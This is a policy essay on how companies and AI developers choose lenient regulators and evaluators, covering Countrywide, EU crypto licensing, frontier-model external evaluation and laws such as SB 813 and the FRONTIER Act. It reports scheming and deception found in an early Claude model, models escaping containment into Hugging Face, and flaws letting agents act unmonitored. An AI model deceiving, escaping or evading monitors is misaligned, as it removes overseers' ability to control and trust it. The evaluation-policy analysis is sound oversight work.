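Countrywide wrote down its reasons for switching regulators, so the case is very clear evidence of forum shopping. It is weaker evidence that the new regulator caused the damage, because Countrywide had made many of its worst loans while the OCC and the Fed still supervised it. It agreed to sell itself to Bank of America in January 2008, only ten months after the switch.

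Having a lenient alternative may have done more harm to the rules for everyone else. When federal agencies drafted guidance on risky mortgages in 2005, opposition from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) helped delay it for almost a year. Susan Bies, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that some colleagues worried about tightening the rules for the banks they regulated when independent mortgage lenders would not have to follow them.

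Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2010. But *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) reports that David Zaring and Dain Donelson found little evidence that the OTS had competed for fees by being lenient, after comparing savings banks with other banks and with institutions that had changed charters. Countrywide's attempt to find an easy regulator doesn't show that the OTS was easy on everyone.

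### Crypto licences in the European Union

MiCA's licensing rules for crypto companies took effect at the end of 2024, and Malta was among the first countries to issue licences. Large exchanges such as OKX and Crypto.com got their licences there. Coinbase had planned to use Ireland as its European base, but got its licence from Luxembourg in 2025 and praised that country's blockchain laws. Companies were comparing regulators, but a regulator can attract them by being faster or better informed, not only by being lenient.

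In July 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators, published a review of how Malta's regulator had licensed one company, which it didn't name. The regulator had enough staff and expertise, but its licensing process only partially met ESMA's expectations. The regulator had granted the licence while important problems were still unresolved, and ESMA thought it should have been more thorough.

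That is a serious finding about one licence. It can't show that Malta was more lenient than other countries, because ESMA didn't put their licences through the same review.

The French, Italian and Austrian market regulators nevertheless responded as if the risk were general. In September 2025, they called for ESMA to supervise the most important crypto companies directly. The head of the French regulator told Reuters that France might refuse to recognise a licence from another member state, but admitted that this would be drastic. MiCA limits what a host country can do alone. A regulator that suspects wrongdoing by a company licensed elsewhere must first notify the home regulator and ESMA, and can then take its own measures if the home regulator's response is inadequate.

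If France did refuse such licences routinely, companies would again have to satisfy the regulator in each market. Central supervision would instead stop companies from shopping for a regulator by leaving only one to apply to. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed giving ESMA supervision of crypto companies and some major exchanges and clearing houses. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Malta's regulator had already objected that centralisation would add bureaucracy and make Europe less competitive. It has business to lose, but the objection isn't foolish, because companies would have nowhere else in the Union to apply if the central regulator were slow or mistaken.

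### What AI developers have done

An AI rule may apply because of where a developer builds its model, where it sells the model, or both. The EU's AI Act covers models on the European market wherever their developers are based. A developer can't avoid the Act by moving from Paris to San Francisco, though it can stop selling in Europe.

The country where a model is developed controls the permits for the data centres used, and its copyright law mostly governs the training. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial in 2025 because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. Developers can therefore train in a country whose copyright law suits them. The EU has tried to limit this by requiring developers who sell general-purpose models there to have a policy for complying with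 EU copyright law, wherever they trained the model.

Rules that depend on sales do little to constrain a model that its developer uses only inside the company, for example to do AI research, however large the market. For such a model, the Brussels effect can't make up for a lenient home government. This matters for risks that arise before release, such as theft of the model or loss of control over it.

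Developers have threatened to leave jurisdictions more often than they have left. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year. In 2024, OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, but it did not threaten to leave itself. The governor vetoed the bill. In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked the company's restructuring, in a dispute over charity law rather than AI safety. OpenAI denied any plan to leave, and it stayed.

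Companies have gone further in withholding products. Google left the EU out when it expanded its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, and launched it there two months later after discussions with the Irish data protection regulator. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones in 2024, blaming EU competition law, and released them the following spring. Meta announced in July 2024 that it wouldn't release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied people living in the EU and companies based there rights to the multimodal models, but Europeans could still use products that others had built with them.

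These actions show that even a large market can't count on every product arriving on time. But the main disputes were over personal data and competition, so they are weak evidence of how developers would respond if a regulator refused to approve a dangerous model. Google and Apple also entered the market after their delays, as Bradford would expect where the market is valuable enough.

There is no well-documented case of a leading AI developer moving its headquarters or its training to another jurisdiction to escape an AI safety law. Such a move would be much harder than Countrywide's, because it would require relocating researchers and data centres rather than filing paperwork. Binding safety rules for the most advanced models are also so new that few developers have had much reason to leave. Regulation could also influence where a developer builds its next data centre, which would not show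 up as a relocation.

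## Who chooses the evaluators of frontier AI models today?

In 2025, Anthropic asked Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether AI models deceive people, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic reported the advice in the model's system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. The company said it had since dealt with the problem, and it released a later version that May.

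Anthropic may have been right that the later version was safer, but it didn't need Apollo to agree. Apart from the legal duties covered in the next section, developers of frontier models (the most advanced models) treat outside evaluators as advisers. The rule is therefore 0-of-n, meaning that none of the n evaluators has to approve, so it is neither conjunctive nor disjunctive.

Advice can still change what a developer does. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked outsiders to review its estimate of the worst harm someone could do by retraining its downloadable model gpt-oss. OpenAI changed its method in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if the findings have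 little influence on a developer's decisions.

### Who examines whose models

METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own and reviews developers' risk reports. SecureBio tests whether models help with dangerous biology. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and Redwood Research looks for ways models could evade a developer's controls. METR and Apollo have each examined models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

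In all these cases, the developer decided whom to invite. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says its members engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It also acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't lose income by criticising a model, but they need the developer's cooperation to access an unreleased one. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can download and test it without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI did in 2025 with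 models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

When a report names several institutes, it doesn't always mean that several checked the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute at first labelled data and later designed tasks, but there is no record of it running a model.

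### Who pays

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, either as direct payment or by covering the cost of using its models. Some decline. Because payment never depends on the result, an evaluator doesn't lose the fee by reporting problems, but still has an interest in being hired again.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to assess its models' behaviour and test Anthropic's safeguards. CNBC (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

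Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt its models. This is hard to reconcile with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, which asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but its staff might still hesitate to embarrass a partner.

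METR depends less on developers for money. It said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while the leading developers employ thousands.

### The pledges of September 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development.

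In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum letter also cites supportive posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

Later that month, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that signed it doesn't need its auditor's consent to release a model.

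Anthropic was the first to name its evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators*, which it published in October 2026, reports that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with other organisations. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

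OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but observed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

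Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Anthropic seems to give broader access, but "employee-like" is its own description, and METR has not yet published what it could and couldn't see.

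### Access and publication

The right to publish evaluations has changed more than the right to choose evaluators. In the contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025, an assessor needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the contract's terms were confidential.

METR and Redwood had somewhat more freedom when each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents in the summer of 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected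 its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

The November agreements let evaluators say what they couldn't examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
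| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Three weeks, one researcher from each, accompanied on site | Broad summary only; OpenAI can redact it |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Four months, six people; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access | One report; OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
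| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | METR publishes the results of its risk assessments |

Some restrictions have good reasons. Publishing an unpatched flaw could help attackers, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Developers also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Other restrictions are harder to defend. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

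The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction on Transluce, since the July incident showed that a model can do harm before its release. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but if it doesn't, outsiders won't know whether it should have.

### How shopping can work without approvals

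Even a developer that needs nobody's approval has a reason to look for an evaluator likely to review its models favourably, because a good outside review helps it convince customers, politicians and its own staff that the models are safe.

Lerner and Tirole's reasoning implies that a developer the public distrusts should pick strict evaluators. OpenAI's choice of four evaluators in November fits this. Mowshowitz criticised the terms but called the evaluators good picks.

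However, the developer can choose a strict evaluator and still control what that evaluator sees. Suppose Ash, the strictest body in the earlier example, wrongly approves 2% of dangerous systems when it has full access, while lenient Cedar wrongly approves 20%. If restrictions on access hide the danger from Ash in a quarter of those systems, Ash approves all of that quarter and 2% of the rest, or 26.5% in total. The developer then gets more wrongful approvals than it would have from Cedar, and they carry Ash's reputation.

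This could happen without any bad intent, for example if a security team restricts access to the most sensitive systems and the danger would show up in those same systems. An evaluator's right to describe its limits helps only if readers pay attention to them. A careful reader of Transluce's report will notice that it leaves out internal-only models, but someone who only hears that "Transluce examined OpenAI" probably won't know that.

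The choice of questions also matters. In their pilots, Apollo examines whether models try to subvert the people controlling them, and Transluce examines whether OpenAI's own tests would catch deception and similar behaviour. Both questions are important, but good answers to them would give little evidence about whether a thief could steal the model. A developer could invite evaluators to examine areas where it expects to do well and leave its weakest area unexamined.

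A developer could also choose which results to report. The 2025 contract excerpts treat an assessor's work and any output from an unreleased model as confidential. A developer using such terms could have four evaluators test a model and let only the one with the most favourable results publish.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks developers to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree, which would make this kind of selection harder. But Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who once led responsible AI work at Meta, as saying outside testers can't change a company's behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools".

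### Signs of dependence

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who worked on the state's new laws about AI evaluators, says some evaluators have admitted to holding back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she recalls them telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". This is the clearest public statement of the problem, but it is second-hand, and she didn't name the evaluators or developers or say what the evaluators had left out.

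METR depended on OpenAI in a more practical way when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. It accepted no payment from OpenAI, but the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the work used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. There were too many records for people to read, so the investigators needed AI to read them, and they used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

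METR could probably have afforded the $400,000, which is less than 1% of the commitments it raised that year, so the credits are weak evidence that it needed OpenAI's money. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator that uses provider credits as having only partial control over its resources, because the provider can withdraw them. Which model the evaluator uses may matter more, because that model might share the blind spots of the one it is investigating.

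The investigators also had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that they spent six days at OpenAI in total, and that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, described the AI agents' analyses as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

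Both explanations could be true, because an employee who gave an evaluator restricted information could also have broken a company policy. Without knowing what the employees shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting legitimate secrets or discouraging candour. In either case, other employees may have become more cautious. Under Apollo's November agreement, evaluators approached by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing would need another route.

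Goodfire's position is awkward for a different reason. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and was turned down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the arrangement seems closer to consulting than independent review, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

However, evaluators don't always lose access when they criticise a developer. METR published an account of how OpenAI's models broke into another company, then helped to expose flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI still invited it back. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, says that being shut out by developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" to his organisation. Evaluators with their own money and other research to do can probably risk being blunt.

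Because there are so few evaluators, a developer that dismissed METR would struggle to find a replacement with the same standing, which limits its ability to shop for a more lenient one. But METR could also become a single point of failure for several developers.

### Has any developer shopped for an evaluator?

There is no publicly documented case of a frontier developer dropping a safety evaluator, or choosing one over another, to get a more favourable result. Outsiders could not easily find such a case, because developers don't have to announce a change of evaluator and confidentiality agreements can hide a review that went badly.

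Evaluators also make few direct comparisons that would show which of them is lenient. Buck Shlegeris says METR deliberately made its *Frontier Risk Report* very hard to use for comparing companies. He argues that when evaluators rely on private information, comparisons can make developers less willing to share it.

The closest case that has been measured is about popularity rather than safety. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These votes determine each model's rating, and developers advertise high ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had tested many private variants of a model there and published only the rating of the variant they chose.

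The study covered about 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers, made from January 2024 to April 2025. To find private variants, the researchers asked anonymous models on the site who had made them. They identified 27 from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If that 17-point gap were typical, each rating would have a standard error of about 15 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 30 points too high. One pair is too little data for a reliable estimate, but it shows how a developer could climb several places by luck.

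Some developers also had more data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. An AI model judges ArenaHard, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be smaller.

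LMArena, which runs the site, said the study contained factual errors and that any developer could submit models for private testing. It said it listed only the version a developer released, and argued that it made no sense to publish ratings for models nobody could use. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome too.

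LMArena's reply is reasonable about luck, because new votes after release would gradually correct a lucky rating. But they wouldn't remove the advantage of trying 27 variants and keeping the one that voters liked best. The released version also sometimes differed from the listed one. Meta promoted Llama 4 with the rating of an experimental version that ranked second, while the version it gave the public ranked 32nd. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. After the study appeared, LMArena also said it would change how it selects models for comparison. It has since begun selling evaluations to AI developers.

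Singh and colleagues could find Meta's private variants because Chatbot Arena had shown them to ordinary visitors. Safety evaluators usually test unreleased models under confidentiality agreements, so researchers would have no comparable way to discover that a developer had withheld the worst of several safety reviews.

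## Which AI laws let a developer choose its approver?

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about independent reviewers of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires developers to hire one. Illinois lawmakers have voted to make large developers hire a reviewer every year, and a bill in Congress would make the largest hire two. In both cases, the developer chooses the reviewer and can release its model whatever the reviewer concludes. The European Union's AI Act lets outside bodies keep a system off the market, but only for a small group of systems.

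Five questions bring out the differences between these laws:

- Does the developer have to undergo a review?
- Who picks the reviewer?
- Who pays?
- Does a refusal block release?
- Must anyone disclose earlier refusals or ended engagements?

The fourth question separates approvers from advisers. If a refusal doesn't block release, a developer doesn't need to look for a body that will give permission, though it may still look for one that will write a flattering report.

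### California

California's SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law doesn't require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or operating AI in California. A company that wants an assessment can choose any designated IVO and pay it a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

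SB 813 requires each IVO to report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes since it applied for designation, but not on which clients left or which assessments went badly.

The benefit of a good assessment is also modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit as relevant, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version of the bill offered much more. Private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. One certificate would have been enough, so a lenient certifier could have saved a developer from paying large damages. Dropping the presumption gave developers much less reason to look for a lenient certifier, or to hire one at all.

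Nine days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the laws, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and until 1 December 2027 to do the first work on the registry. The order also asked for expert advice on whether to go further and require large developers to embed IVOs in their laboratories and have them verify safety frameworks and risk assessments.

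The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, and be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. The governor's summary does not specify whether a failed verification would stop a release without a shutdown order.

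CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports two further recommendations on the choice of reviewer. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer hired their own. Companies would probably still pay the auditors, because the experts also suggest a surcharge on those fees. None of this is law yet, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

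### Illinois and New York

California's legislature had tried to require audits before. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several bills that lost their audit requirements or failed to pass. One was SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks. An earlier version would also have required an independent audit every year.

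Business groups opposed such duties in a letter about AB 1405, arguing that auditors need recognised credentials, clear standards and penalties for misconduct, and that AI auditing hardly exists as a profession. The objection is accurate, though it also suits companies that don't want audits. It helps explain why California started by defining auditors instead of requiring audits.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, before an AI auditing profession had developed, and the governor signalled that he would sign it. The bill largely copies California's SB 53, but requires developers of large models to hire an independent auditor each year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any important departures and assesses the company's internal controls. State officials can see the report,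 and the developer publishes a summary.

The developer can choose any competent auditor, and a bad report doesn't block a release. It may lead to enforcement by the state, which is a slower deterrent. The report must also list the auditor's staff, methods and conflicts of interest. According to the committee's summary, it doesn't have to name an earlier auditor who left or whom the developer dismissed.

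New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026, and the Act now closely resembles SB 53. From 1 January 2027, it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't require an outside audit, so developers have no auditor to choose.

### Two reviewers under the FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would require two separate reviews of the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took the bill out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. They introduced it in July 2026 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

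Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a "large" developer has to hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer also has to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, to assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A company counts as very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

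The auditor therefore checks whether the developer kept its promises, and the IVO checks whether those promises were adequate. An earlier draft of the Great American AI Act gave both jobs to a single IVO. Splitting them gives a second organisation a chance to notice a problem, although the bill does not expressly prohibit hiring one firm for both.

This law combines the two approval rules. With three licensed IVOs and four qualified auditors, a developer could satisfy it with any of 12 pairs. If release required approval from both reviewers, the arrangement would be conjunctive between the two kinds of review and disjunctive within each. The developer couldn't avoid the IVO's assessment by finding a lenient auditor, but it could look for the most lenient reviewer of each kind.

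However, release doesn't depend on either. The IVO submits a report at least every six months and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about them, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion on whether that is enough. The developer may go ahead even if the opinion is unfavourable.

Only the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk has to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full finding. The developer can't take the decision to a different official, so this is a true veto. But the Secretary has to act to use it, and until then the developer has permission by default.

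The bill makes it hard for a developer to hide a bad report, because the IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the developer has to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The bill is weaker before a report exists, because neither side has to announce that an engagement has ended. If a developer dismissed its IVO after four months, the only public sign of a disagreement might be a new IVO's name in the developer's next submission.

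The developer may pay the compliance auditor, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't specify who pays the IVO, but presumably the developer would, since it retains the IVO.

### One federal system or several states

The FRONTIER Act would also limit states' ability to add reviewers of their own. It would bar them from adopting or enforcing laws that place new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws. SB 813 might survive because it places no duty on developers, but the compulsory verification that California is now considering probably would not.

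This would spare developers from repeating much the same audit for several states. It would also remove a possible safeguard, since no state could require a second verifier in case the federal one missed a danger. That loss might be smaller than it seems, because SB 813 tells California's agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere where practicable. If other states did the same, one auditor's report could satisfy them all.

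In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to committee on 23 July. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. California could then require a verifier of its own choosing, and the largest developers would need reviews by both an IVO they had picked and one they hadn't. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

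### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider, its term for the developer or seller, puts a high-risk AI system on the market. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself and needs no one else's approval.

Article 43 has stricter rules for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance or infer people's emotions. If the provider has fully applied official European standards, it can choose to assess its own system or go to a notified body. If it hasn't, or if the standards don't exist, it must go to a notified body. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation, can ask for more tests, and refuses a certificate if the system doesn't comply.

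A notified body's refusal under Annex VII keeps the system off the market, so the reviewer is an approver in this case. The provider may choose any notified body and pays its fees, as medical device makers do.

However, when the system is for the police, for immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions, a public authority acts as the notified body. This is usually the data protection authority, or the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions. A company can therefore pick its assessor if it sells face recognition software to a football stadium, but not if it sells the same software to the police. A police supplier can still avoid an outside assessment if it has fully applied the official standards.

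The Act also makes it harder to try one notified body after another. The provider has to declare in writing that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body. Under Article 45, notified bodies have to tell each other about approvals and certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. If a system is refused because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

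Article 45 doesn't cover applications that a provider withdrew before a decision, but the rules for medical devices do. The written declaration might cover some of them, though a provider that had revised its documents could argue that the new application wasn't the same one.

No provider needs one of these certificates yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses, such as biometrics, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Those products will mostly go through their existing approval procedures, with an added check on the AI.

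General-purpose models, including the most advanced ones, don't need a notified body's certificate. Providers of the riskiest models have to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice calls for independent evaluators in many cases. The European Commission can demand that a provider restrict or recall a model, so its role is closer to the American Secretary's under the FRONTIER Act than to a notified body's.

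| Law or proposal | Is review compulsory? | Who picks the reviewer? | Who pays? | Does refusal block release? | Are earlier refusals or ended engagements disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Developer | Developer may, but not by result | No | SB 813 has no such duty |
| California's November recommendations | Yes | Undecided; possibly the state | Probably the developer | Unclear; state could order an emergency shutdown | Undecided |
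| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Developer | Probably the developer | No | Audit summary is public; no listed duty to name earlier auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No reviewer needed | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yes, every year, for large developers | Developer | Developer may, but not by result | No | Redacted report is public; ended engagements aren't |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Yes, continuously, for very large developers | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Not specified; probably the developer | No; only the Secretary can block | Government gets every report; no duty to announce ended engagements |
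| EU AI Act, biometric systems | Yes, unless the provider fully applies official standards | Provider | Provider | Yes | Notified bodies share refusals |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems for police, migration or EU bodies | Same | The law assigns an authority | Not specified | Yes | Same |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No outside approval | – | – | Commission can restrict or recall | – |

### The case for competing verifiers

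Letting developers choose among private verifiers is a deliberate policy, which Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who studies regulation, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defend in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, but that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. They propose a market in which the government decides what outcomes are acceptable and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would devise the tests and rules.

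For self-driving cars, a government could set a maximum accident rate and let private regulators work out how to keep cars below it. A regulator with a better simulator could offer the same safety with less delay and win customers from slower regulators. This would give regulators a reason to invest in testing and hire experts whom a government department couldn't afford.

Hadfield and Clark recognise that regulators could also compete by being lenient. The licence is supposed to prevent this, because a regulator loses the right to operate if its customers cause too many accidents.

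SB 813 grew out of similar thinking. Its sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, has promoted IVOs as a way to combine private expertise with public authority. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argued that independent experts could adapt standards quickly as AI changed. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the state should set goals such as safety and privacy, and accredited experts should verify whether AI systems meet them.

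The June version of SB 813 would have had a seven-member commission set standards. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, objected that seven people couldn't understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The Chamber unintentionally strengthened the argument about expertise, because several specialised verifiers might come closer to covering all those fields. The enacted law dropped the commission and required the agency to convene working groups of engineers and safety experts.

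The FRONTIER Act follows the model more closely than SB 813 does, because the largest developers would have to use a verifier. An applicant for an IVO licence proposes its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable protection, unless the IVO spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

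This depends on the government being able to tell whether the outcome has been achieved. Accident rates for cars are easy to measure. Under the FRONTIER Act, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to judge. For example, a model might have $500 million in benefits and some chance of contributing to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 expects $1 billion of harm and finds the protection inadequate. One that puts it at 1 in 100,000 expects $10 million and finds it adequate. Both could defend their estimates, so the developer would have reason to hire the second.

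### How to reward a vigilant verifier

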